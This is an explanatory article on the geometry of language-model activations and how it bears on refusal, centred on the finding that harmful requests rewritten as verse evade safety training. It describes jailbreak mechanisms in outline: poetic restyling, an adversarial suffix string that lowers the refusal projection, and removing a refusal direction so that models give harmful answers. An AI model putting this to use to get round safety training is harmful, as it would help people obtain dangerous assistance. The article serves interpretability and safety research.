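# Representation geometry and refusal: why prompts with the same meaning can get different safety responses from a language model

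## The map-and-alarms explanation and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt piece by piece to produce an answer. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, but the refusals depend on wording. A model may refuse a harmful request in plain prose but answer it in another language or in verse. Researchers who study this gap examine what happens to the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes between prompt and answer, when the same request is worded differently.

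Icaro Lab, an Italian research group that works with scholars from the University of Rome, gave one common explanation to Wired in late November 2025. In this explanation, a model's internal representation is a map in thousands of dimensions, and its safety mechanisms are alarms in certain regions of the map. A harmful request in plain words passes through a region with an alarm, and the model refuses. Restyling the request (rewording it in another form, such as verse, with the intention of keeping its meaning) changes its route so that it misses the alarms, and the model answers.

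The map-and-alarms explanation was a conjecture about models' internal states, prompted by an experiment that did not measure them. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) describes putting 1,200 harmful prompts to 25 models, first in prose and then in verse. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% to 43.07%, with an increase in 24 of the 25 models. The team queried the models from outside, and the paper lists among its limitations that the study does not yet identify the mechanism. According to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), co-author Federico Pierucci said in December 2025 that it remained unclear why verse works so well, and that the group was still trying to find out whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor contributed most to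 the effect.

One of the lab's papers, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar-sounding but different claim, that poetic prompts occupy regions of the *input space* (the set of possible texts) that pretraining covers well and safety training covers thinly. The map in the Wired account is a space of the model's internal states. Someone with access to the training data could check the claim about texts by counting poems, but checking the claim about internal states requires measuring those states. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might never have met a harmful poem in safety training and still process such a poem internally much as it processes the prose version.

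### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

A model given a harmless question such as "How do I repot a fern?" first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models split text differently, but one might produce eight tokens here: "How", "do", "I", "rep", "ot", "a", "fern" and the question mark. The model then turns each token into a vector, which here just means a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. Each number corresponds to one of the "thousands of dimensions" in the analogy.

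The vectors then pass through a series of layers, processing stages that share a design and differ in their learned numbers. Qwen3-14B, the open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) in which Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, followed up the poetry result by studying attention, has 40 layers. Each token keeps one running vector all the way through, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $x^l$ is that vector as it enters layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

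$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}, \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}.$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads (40 in Qwen3-14B), and each head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it. The weights sum to one, and the head mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. At the question mark, one head might put most of its weight on "fern" and another on the two halves of "repot". After a few layers, the vector at the question mark can therefore carry a good deal of information about the whole question, which is why researchers often take their readings at the last token of a prompt.

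An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. The fern question has eight tokens and the model has 40 layers, so the question has 320 activations in the residual stream alone. To give a prompt a single location on the map, a researcher must choose one token and layer or average over several, and a different choice may give a different result.

### Directions, projections and angles

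A direction is a vector of length one in activation space that researchers take to represent one property, such as a topic. A model might have a gardening direction, with activations for the fern question extending far along it and those for a question about tax returns hardly at all. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that language models represent features as directions, and describes work that measures traits such as sycophancy by how far activations extend along a matching direction.

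That quantity is the projection. We compute it with the dot product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. In an example with two dimensions instead of thousands, if the fern question has the activation $(3, 4)$ and gardening is the direction $(1, 0)$, the projection is $3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 = 3$.

Cosine similarity leaves length out of account and compares only where two vectors point:

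$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The activation $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so its cosine with the gardening direction is $3/5 = 0.6$. Doubling the activation to $(6, 8)$ doubles the projection from 3 to 6, but the cosine stays at 0.6.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in either sign. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore well above chance, even though two directions with that cosine would look nearly perpendicular on a paper map. Unlike random directions, real activations can share a large common component, which raises the cosine even between unrelated prompts. A cosine between two activations therefore means little without the figure for unrelated prompts as a baseline.

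### Reading an activation and changing one

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal states. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes as "lightweight" classifiers, often logistic regressions, which language researchers first used to look for things like parts of speech and syntactic structure. To build one for gardening, a researcher would run a thousand questions through the model, half of them about gardening, record the activation $h$ at the last token of some layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

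$$p(\text{gardening}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for gardening questions and near 0 for the rest. The model itself stays frozen throughout. The weights $w$, scaled to length one, are a direction, and the probe's score is a rescaled projection onto it. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, the residual stream is the most common target for probes, and training a separate probe at each layer shows at what depth a property becomes easiest to read.

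Researchers test a probe on examples that were not used to train it. Accuracy is the share of these it classifies correctly, which can make a poor probe look good when one class is rare. If 8 answers in 100 are unsafe, a probe that ignores the activation and always says "safe" has an accuracy of 92%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unsafe case than to a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, while random guessing and the always-safe probe both score 0.5.

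*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that high probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model uses the information in its later computations, and that a probe may extract the information in a way unrelated to what the model does. For example, a probe could identify the topic of the fern question perfectly at layer 20 even if the topic had no effect on any later computation.

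To test whether a component affects the output, researchers use an intervention, which means they change an activation during a run and watch what the model produces. If lowering the projection on the gardening direction makes the model lose track of the fern question, then that component was necessary for the answer. If raising it during the tax question makes the model bring up compost, then the component is sufficient, at least at that strength. *Mechanist* (2026), which catalogues 32 methods for analysing models, makes the same distinction between what a probe can decode and what has causal importance, and adds that an intervention is only as good as its choice of comparison. A large enough change in any direction will garble the output, so the result is informative when an equally large change in a random direction leaves the answer intact.

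### Safety training and refusal

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, including a fair amount of poetry. Safety training, which comes afterwards, may have the model imitate approved answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, or judge answers against a written set of principles. According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, these methods all expose the model to examples of prompts and responses together with signals of preferred behaviour, and the model learns from these to refuse many harmful requests.

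That procedure adjusts the parameters until the model refuses where the training examples show it should. No step places an alarm anywhere. The internal arrangement that produces the refusals is a by-product of training, so researchers have to discover it afterward.

Refusal also needs a definition. In the poetry study, three language models labelled each response safe or unsafe by majority vote, and human annotators checked a sample. All three models were also among the 25 being tested. Refusals counted as safe, but so did responses that discussed the poem's imagery vaguely and gave no useful information. The rate of unsafe responses is therefore a rough guide to how often a model refuses, and experiments on how refusal works inside a model need a stricter count.

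### Four claims inside the explanation

We can use these terms to split the analogy into four testable claims, each requiring its own kind of measurement.

1. Meaning has a location. If so, prompts that ask for the same thing in different words should have activations that resemble one another more than they resemble those of other requests. Cosine similarity bears on this, provided the comparison includes unrelated prompts: the fern question in prose, in a couplet and in Italian, against a question about tax returns in the same three forms. So does a probe that learns a topic from prose and then has to recognise it in verse. The weak point is the matching of the prompts. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that some drift in meaning comes with turning prose into verse, although fewer than 1% of their rewritten prompts left the original category of harm. Where the meaning has drifted, a difference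 between two activations may reflect the drift and have little to do with style.

2. Restyling changes the location. In a trivial sense it must, since different tokens produce different numbers. The claim becomes interesting if verse shifts activations in a consistent way whatever the topic. To test that, one can subtract the activation of each plain prompt from that of its restyled partner and check by cosine similarity whether the differences point the same way. A probe for style gives further evidence. Icaro Lab has not settled this for its own case. Its research agenda of January 2026 put off working with concepts in activation space as too demanding for limited resources and proposed to compare attention patterns first. The follow-up study did that, and Sorokoletova and colleagues leave to future work the question whether a "poetic" direction exists at all.

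3. Refusal depends on location. A probe that predicts refusals from activations is a start, but harmful requests differ from harmless ones in vocabulary, topic and tone, and the probe may have latched onto any of these. Here the evidence has to come from interventions that leave the prompt alone, change the activation and see whether the refusal comes or goes. There is also the matter of what shape an alarmed region has. The simplest candidate is a refusal direction, the direction that separates the activations of refused prompts from those of answered ones, with a threshold on the projection. A threshold of this kind cuts the whole space in two, which is some way from the scattered districts that the word "regions" brings to mind.

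4. Restyled prompts land where refusal is weak. This is the step that is supposed to explain the poetry result, and it does not follow from the other three. Suppose refusal depends only on the first coordinate and sets in above 2. A harmful prompt at $(3, 4)$ gets a refusal. A restyled version at $(3, 9)$ has moved five units and still gets one, because the move was perpendicular to the refusal direction. Another version at $(1.5, 4)$ has moved only one and a half units and gets an answer. Showing that verse moves a prompt a long way therefore proves nothing about refusal. The measurement has to be the projection of restyled harmful prompts on the refusal direction, set against what the model went on to do with each of them. An intervention could then test whether restoring the lost projection restores the refusal.

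Any explanation of where verse falls on the map must also account for the large differences between models. In the poetry study, verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by 3 for Anthropic's, and slightly lowered it for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The alarms of the models that verse affected less may cover more of the map. But within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave the fewest unsafe answers to verse, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that small models may fail to understand what a poem is asking for. If so, a small model's safe answer to a poem would not show how much of the map its alarms cover.

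Outsiders cannot measure activations in Claude or GPT-5 because the models' parameters are private. They can measure activations in open-weight models, among which the increase varies nearly as widely. It was 8 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 68 for DeepSeek's V3.1. If the map explanation is right, restyling a harmful prompt should reduce its projection on the refusal direction much more in the DeepSeek model than in the OpenAI one.

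## How activations carry meaning and style

The claims that meaning has a location and that restyling changes it both depend on how a model packs everything it has computed about a text into one list of numbers. Most work on this starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put into the form that researchers usually cite: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language or its topic. If feature $i$ has the direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is a sum:

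$$x = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + f_3 W_3 + \cdots$$

For the fern question, the sum might contain a large term for gardening, terms for English and an everyday register, and several hundred others. The strengths can depend on the text in very complicated ways, since only the step from strengths to activation has to be a simple sum.

One possible reason training produces such sums is that most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying and adding, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If a feature has a direction, a component in the next layer can pick it out with one dot product, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to recover. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) contains a proof that, in a simplified mathematical model of language, learning which words follow which contexts produces linear structure, whatever the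 architecture.

If the hypothesis is right, restyling plain prompts in the same way shifts their activations by the same vector, whatever the topic and however large the meaning and style parts are. The sizes do affect which prompts are close together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a meaning part of length 8 and a perpendicular style part of length 6, giving a total length of 10. Two prompts with the same meaning in unrelated styles then have a cosine of $64/100 = 0.64$, and two prompts with unrelated meanings in the same style have a cosine of $36/100 = 0.36$. If the two lengths are swapped, the order reverses, and two poems on different subjects are closer together than a poem and its prose version. So if activations really are sums of this kind, they can encode both meaning and style, and the relative size of the two parts determines which one nearby prompts share.

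### What "linear" can mean

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that researchers have used "linear" in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, word pairs that differ in the same respect are separated by roughly parallel vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points in roughly the same direction as "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to an activation changes one concept in the output without changing the others.

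Park and colleagues proved that these senses fit together, under certain conditions, at the very end of the model. There the model has one vector $\lambda$ for the prompt so far and one vector $\gamma$ for each word it might produce next, and the probability of a word is proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma}$. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

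$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}}).$$

If the word differences all point along one male–female direction, the right-hand side is a rescaled projection onto that direction, which is what a linear probe computes. If we add to $\lambda$ a vector that has a positive dot product with the male–female direction and a zero dot product with the direction for capital letters, "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king", but the odds between "King" and "king" don't change.

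They tested this in LLaMA-2 7B on 27 concepts. For each concept, they averaged the differences over many word pairs, leaving out the pair under test. They then checked whether that pair lined up with the average better than 100,000 random pairs did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction they got from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, which the male–female direction did not. When they pushed the model along the male–female direction after the words "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely continuation and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

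One of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested comes close to style. It pairs common words with less common synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible", and the differences between the paired words also share a direction. Word choice can therefore vary along a line while the meaning stays roughly fixed. But this result concerns single words in the model's output vocabulary, and a poem differs from its prose version in much more than the rarity of its words.

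The proofs also cover only the last layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn against using these proofs to justify claims about earlier layers, where much of the experimental work takes place. For example, one study in their survey found that probes and interventions for six behaviours, including refusal, worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

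### More directions than dimensions

If feature directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a model with 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 features. It can hold more if the directions can overlap slightly, as random directions do, with a typical cosine of 0.016.

That figure comes from rotating the space so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, they all have the same average, $1/4096$. A typical coordinate therefore has a size of about $1/64$. A cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 occurs about once in seven billion pairs. Since 100,000 random directions form about five billion pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than 0.1 is less than one. Elhage and colleagues note that the number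 of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition.

Superposition has a drawback called interference. Projecting onto the gardening direction gives the strength of gardening plus a little of every other active feature. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, the errors partly cancel and come to about $\sqrt{100}/64$, or 0.16, which is tolerable when gardening has strength 1. With 4,096 active, the typical error is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most texts.

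Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature produces a false reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ on each neighbour, which a later non-linear step has to filter out. They cautioned that it is "very unclear" what carries over from such toy networks to real ones.

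The same arithmetic weakens one of the LLaMA-2 results. Park and colleagues found that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, have nearly perpendicular directions under an inner product (a way of computing projections) that they derived from the model's vocabulary. Lee and colleagues report the later objection that random vectors are nearly perpendicular too, and a LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, raises the same objection. Nearly perpendicular directions for "verse" and "harmful" would therefore be the default, and only a cosine well above chance would need explaining.

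### Curved features and separate states

Some features do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need two or more dimensions and that no rotation can split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently, because they would then be two separate one-dimensional features. The days of the week passed the test, and in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B they lie in calendar order around a circle, as do the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles for problems like finding the day two days after Monday.

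Engels and colleagues still call a circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. They keep the idea that an activation is a sum, but let each term span a small group of dimensions instead of a single direction. Circular features do contradict what Lee and colleagues call the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a line. Their survey lists other exceptions, including spirals for numbers and for the periodic table. The weak version, that some features are lines, is compatible with any number of exceptions, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

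The weekday circle is less continuous than it looked. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the positions between neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, represent anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers moved the activation of a weekday token around the circle at layer 2, in equal steps, and measured how much the output and the later layers changed. They found almost no change near each of the seven days, but the output changed fast between days. Time of day, the obvious candidate for what lies between days, barely affected the activation's position on the circle: naming an hour turned it by at most 6.3 degrees, against 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" turned it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle left the model's predicted hour almost unchanged, while an equally large push out of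 the plane, along the difference between late and early hours, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

A smooth curve through a few measured points is weak evidence about what lies between them, so a researcher who finds prose and verse in two different places cannot assume that the points in between represent a mix of the two. The plateaus give some support to the idea of regions. Gupta and colleagues build on earlier findings that activations from ordinary text can sit in stable areas, where small changes have little effect, and that behaviour changes quickly at the boundaries. If refusal worked like the weekdays (nobody has shown here that it does), a large shift in style might leave a prompt on the same plateau, while a much smaller shift near the edge might change whether the model refuses.

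### From wording to next token

How similar two prompts' activations are depends on the layer. At the first layer of a Llama model, each token's vector depends only on the token itself. The fern question and a question about tax returns both end in a question mark, so their last-token activations are identical, with a cosine of 1. "Tell me how to repot a fern." ends in a full stop, so its last-token activation is different. Comparing last-token activations at this layer therefore shows whether the prompts end in the same punctuation, not whether they have similar meanings.

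As the vectors move up through the layers, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and more abstract properties become readable. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the last ones. The middle layers are also best for political perspective, and accuracy for places and dates levels off about halfway up.

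Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on how the property is defined. One experiment used a model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which seemed to show that the model did not represent the board linearly. The same kind of probe reached 99% at layer 4 when it was retrained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model represented the pieces by player rather than by color, which the researchers had not thought of at first. A failed probe for "poetry" could have a similar explanation.

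In the last layers, the model uses the activation to predict the next token. By the formula for $P(\text{queen})$ above, the final layer's activation affects the output only through the probability it gives each word. Two unrelated questions can therefore have similar activations there if the model is about to reply "Sure" to both, and a question and its verse version can be far apart if the model is about to answer only one of them in rhyme. So a late-layer difference between two prompts may reflect the coming answer more than how the model processed the request.

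According to the theory, the last layer should be linear, but most experiments find the clearest lines in the middle layers, and the curved exceptions come mostly from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They propose that anyone making a claim about linear representation should specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the set of texts, and whether the claim concerns the presence of a feature or the model's use of it. Results do vary with such details. For example, GloVe, an early system that gave each word one fixed vector, solved 75% of one set of word analogies by vector arithmetic but under 30% of a larger set.

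### Topics in eleven models

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement of meaning in this literature in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They ran scientific abstracts from six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics) through 11 open models, the newest from January 2025. They used 14,560 to 20,000 abstracts per field and recorded the activation of the last token at every layer. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they used a support vector machine to look for a flat boundary with all of one field on one side and all of the other on the opposite side. This method searches for the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two groups.

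| Model | Dimensions | Most separable layer | Average accuracy | Pairs fully separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 38–40 of 40 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 of 32 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 4,096 | 28 of 28 | 99.85% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 40 of 42 | 99.84% | 14 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32 of 32 | 99.77% | 14 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 28 of 28 | 99.77% | 14 of 15 |
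| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 25 of 26 | 99.70% | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 47 of 48 | 98.70% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 35 of 36 | 98.17% | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 24 of 24 | 97.53% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 12 of 12 | 96.68% | 0 of 15 |

The pair that most often resisted separation was computer science and electrical engineering, which overlap a good deal in real life.

A flat boundary can separate any two groups of points when there are fewer points than dimensions, so Saglam and colleagues left out two fields that had too few. As a rule of thumb, a boundary can perfectly split randomly labelled points only while there are fewer than about two points per dimension, or roughly 8,200 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Every pair of fields had more than 31,000, so the separation reflects something in the texts. However, the researchers fit and scored each boundary on the same abstracts,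 so the figures show that a boundary exists but don't measure how well it would sort new abstracts.

The separation depended on more than giveaway words. When Saglam and colleagues masked words, starting with the rarest, computer science and electrical engineering merged at the 10% setting, but most other pairs of fields stayed apart until 50–60%. Past that point, the abstracts could have come from any technical field. Grammar and general phrasing evidently help distinguish fields. Physicists and biologists also write differently, so the separation is harder to attribute to meaning alone.

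Separability rose towards the last layers, whereas the studies in Lee and colleagues' survey mostly found a peak in the middle layers. The two findings concern different properties and different tests, so they need not conflict. In the Gemma models, separability dropped in the layers that attend only to nearby tokens, then recovered in the next layer. Anyone who measures a prompt's location at a single layer could therefore pick one where separability is temporarily low.

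### The same content in different form

Saglam and colleagues also took questions from three standard tests and added a 15-token instruction to think step by step to one copy of each. The activations for copies with and without the instruction became perfectly separable in the later layers, more readily than those for the scientific fields had. Moving an activation along the difference between the two groups' averages made the model answer step by step without the instruction. They regard this as preliminary evidence that one vector can produce the instruction's effect.

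Adding an instruction to questions can make their activations perfectly separable from those of the original questions without moving them far. If every original activation has length 100 and the instruction adds the same perpendicular vector of length 1 to each, a flat boundary can separate the two groups perfectly, even though the cosine between the two versions of a question is 0.99995. The instruction also calls for a different kind of answer, so some of the shift presumably reflects the coming output.

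The weekday study contains a better-controlled comparison. Gupta and colleagues took passages of web text that ended in a weekday and made six more versions of each, swapping in the other days. The surrounding text shifted all seven activations together and did not rotate them around the circle. This is what we would expect if each activation is the sum of a day part and a context part, because changing the context would leave the differences between days intact. However, they measured the activations at the weekday token itself, which is the same word in every context, whereas a paraphrase also changes the words that carry the meaning.

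Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, had three language models answer 300,000 real questions, each in two styles, using combinations of 1,010 style features. A separate encoder turned the answers into style vectors. Answers in the same style clustered together although their subjects differed, and a decoder could recover a description of the style from its vector. Kim and Jurgens also cite earlier work in which controlled changes of style shifted such vectors in a consistent direction. Researchers train encoders of this kind to place texts by the same author close together, which favors encoders that ignore the subject. The clusters show that style is regular enough for a network to isolate, but an ordinary chat model has no such training objective and may separate style from subject much less cleanly.

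Saglam and colleagues collected about 260,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, which sorts them by intent (benign or harmful) and by framing (direct or wrapped in an adversarial scenario). At the final layer of the chat models they tested, the four groups formed distinct clusters. A small network trained on these activations in Llama 3.1 8B distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones, including framed prompts, with an AUC of 0.98. The activations therefore carry information about intent that survives a change of framing. It is less clear whether the clusters also reflect framing itself, because the direct prompts average 15 to 19 tokens and the framed ones 155 to 186, so length alone might separate them.

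### How far the same meaning gives the same activation

The evidence supports the claim that meaning has a location, but only in a weaker form. Broad subject matter reliably affects activations in models from five developers, and in the weekday experiment the content kept its own geometry while the context changed. But a field of science is much broader than a single request. The claim needs evidence that, for example, the fern question in prose lies closer to the fern question in a couplet than to a question about repotting a cactus. Evidence that activations differ between physics and biology does not show this.

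The evidence suggests that restyling shifts prompts consistently rather than scattering them to unrelated places, at least when it adds instructions or changes the context. These experiments do not settle whether verse has the same effect. WildJailbreak would allow a closer test because its framed harmful prompts are rewrites of direct ones, but Saglam and colleagues compared the groups as wholes instead of comparing each request with its rewrite. Pairwise comparison is needed because two groups can form separate clusters whether their members all moved by the same vector or each moved by its own.

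Even a large and consistent shift affects refusal only by changing the projection on the refusal direction. If verse moves every prompt by 10 units in a random direction, that projection typically changes by $10/64$, or about 0.16, and is as likely to rise as to fall. If the verse direction instead has a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction, the same shift lowers the projection by 3. The map explanation requires something like the second case, and how much a drop of 3 would matter depends on how the model represents refusal.

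## How refusal is represented: one direction or several

Whether a drop of 3 in the projection ends a refusal depends on how far above the threshold the prompt started and on whether the model relies on a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued for the simplest proposal, that each chat model has one direction whose presence makes it refuse. Much of the later work builds on that claim or tries to correct it.

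### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations just after the instruction, at the tokens that the chat format inserts before the answer. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. The refusal direction is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length one:

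$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Averaging within each set cancels most of the variation among its prompts and keeps the differences between the two sets. Each combination of layer and token position gives its own vector. For each model, the researchers chose one vector based on how it affected refusal in a separate group of prompts.

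They then ran two causal tests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a standard test set. Removing the refusal direction from the activations lowered refusal rates, and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In these tests, the direction was both necessary for refusal and sufficient to cause it.

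Removing the direction left the models' other abilities mostly intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

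One result fits the single-direction account less well. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the effect of removing the direction from Llama-2 depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without its default system prompt, but to only 4.4% with it. In the Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference. Llama-2 could apparently still refuse without the removed direction.

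All 13 models start their answer immediately. The single-direction result is weaker in reasoning models, which first work through the prompt in a written chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four of them. Removing a refusal direction again led to more harmful answers, but less reliably, and it typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

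Yamaguchi and colleagues also generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains for the same prompt. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was almost fixed once the chain was complete. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain sometimes determined the outcome. One opening could lead to an answer almost every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to a refusal every time. A projection measured at the end of the prompt therefore cannot fully predict refusal in such models. This complicates the poetry study's comparison between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's V3.1, because the gpt-oss models reason before they answer.

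### A toy example with three axes

Suppose that activations have only three dimensions: harmful content, plain-request form and verse form. Zero is the average on each axis. The refusal direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and the model refuses when the projection is above 1. A harmful request in plain words at $(2, 1, 0)$ has the projection

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 2.0,$$

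so the model refuses. The table compares it with four other requests.

| Request | Activation | Distance from the plain harmful request | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain words | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | Refusal |
| Harmful, first verse version | (2, −1, 3) | 3.6 | 0.4 | Answer |
| Harmful, second verse version | (2, 1, 3) | 3.0 | 2.0 | Refusal |
| Harmful, slightly reworded | (2, −0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.8 | Answer |
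| Harmless, plain words | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 | Answer |

Only movement along the refusal direction changes whether the model refuses. The first verse version has as much harmful content as the plain request, but it has two fewer units of plain-request form, which lowers its projection onto the refusal direction by 1.6. The second gains as much verse form as the first and moves almost as far, but its projection stays the same because it moves perpendicular to that direction. The slightly reworded request moves less than half as far as the first verse version, but the model still answers it.

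A refusal direction can include the form of a request if the refused and answered prompts used to compute it differ in form. Suppose the harmful set happened to contain more blunt one-line requests, so the refused prompts average $(2, 1.5, 0)$ and the answered ones average $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. The difference is $(1.5, 2, 0)$, which has length 2.5, so the unit direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The third coordinate is zero because neither set contained verse, so it doesn't rule out an effect of verse on refusal in the model. The same limitation applies to a real refusal direction computed from prose.

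Arditi and colleagues found a case similar to the first verse version in Qwen 1.8B, using a machine-generated string instead of a poem. Appending the string to a harmful request made the model answer. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the string, and with random text of the same length. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the last token was high for the original requests and stayed high with the random text. With the machine-generated string, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, even though the harmful words were still in the prompt.

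They also traced the drop to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction in this model. These heads normally attend to the words of the request. When the string was added, they shifted their attention to it and wrote much less along the refusal direction. The experiment covers one model and one string, and the string follows the request, whereas a poem replaces its words. Still, the experiment shows that changing the text alone can lower the projection, and that the amount of added text does not explain the drop.

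### What the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what their direction represents. They computed it from averages over harmful and harmless instructions, so it could just as easily represent "harm" or "danger" as a readiness to refuse. Their causal tests cannot distinguish these readings, because if a model first represents harm and then refuses because of it, removing either representation should prevent the refusal. Later researchers have separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

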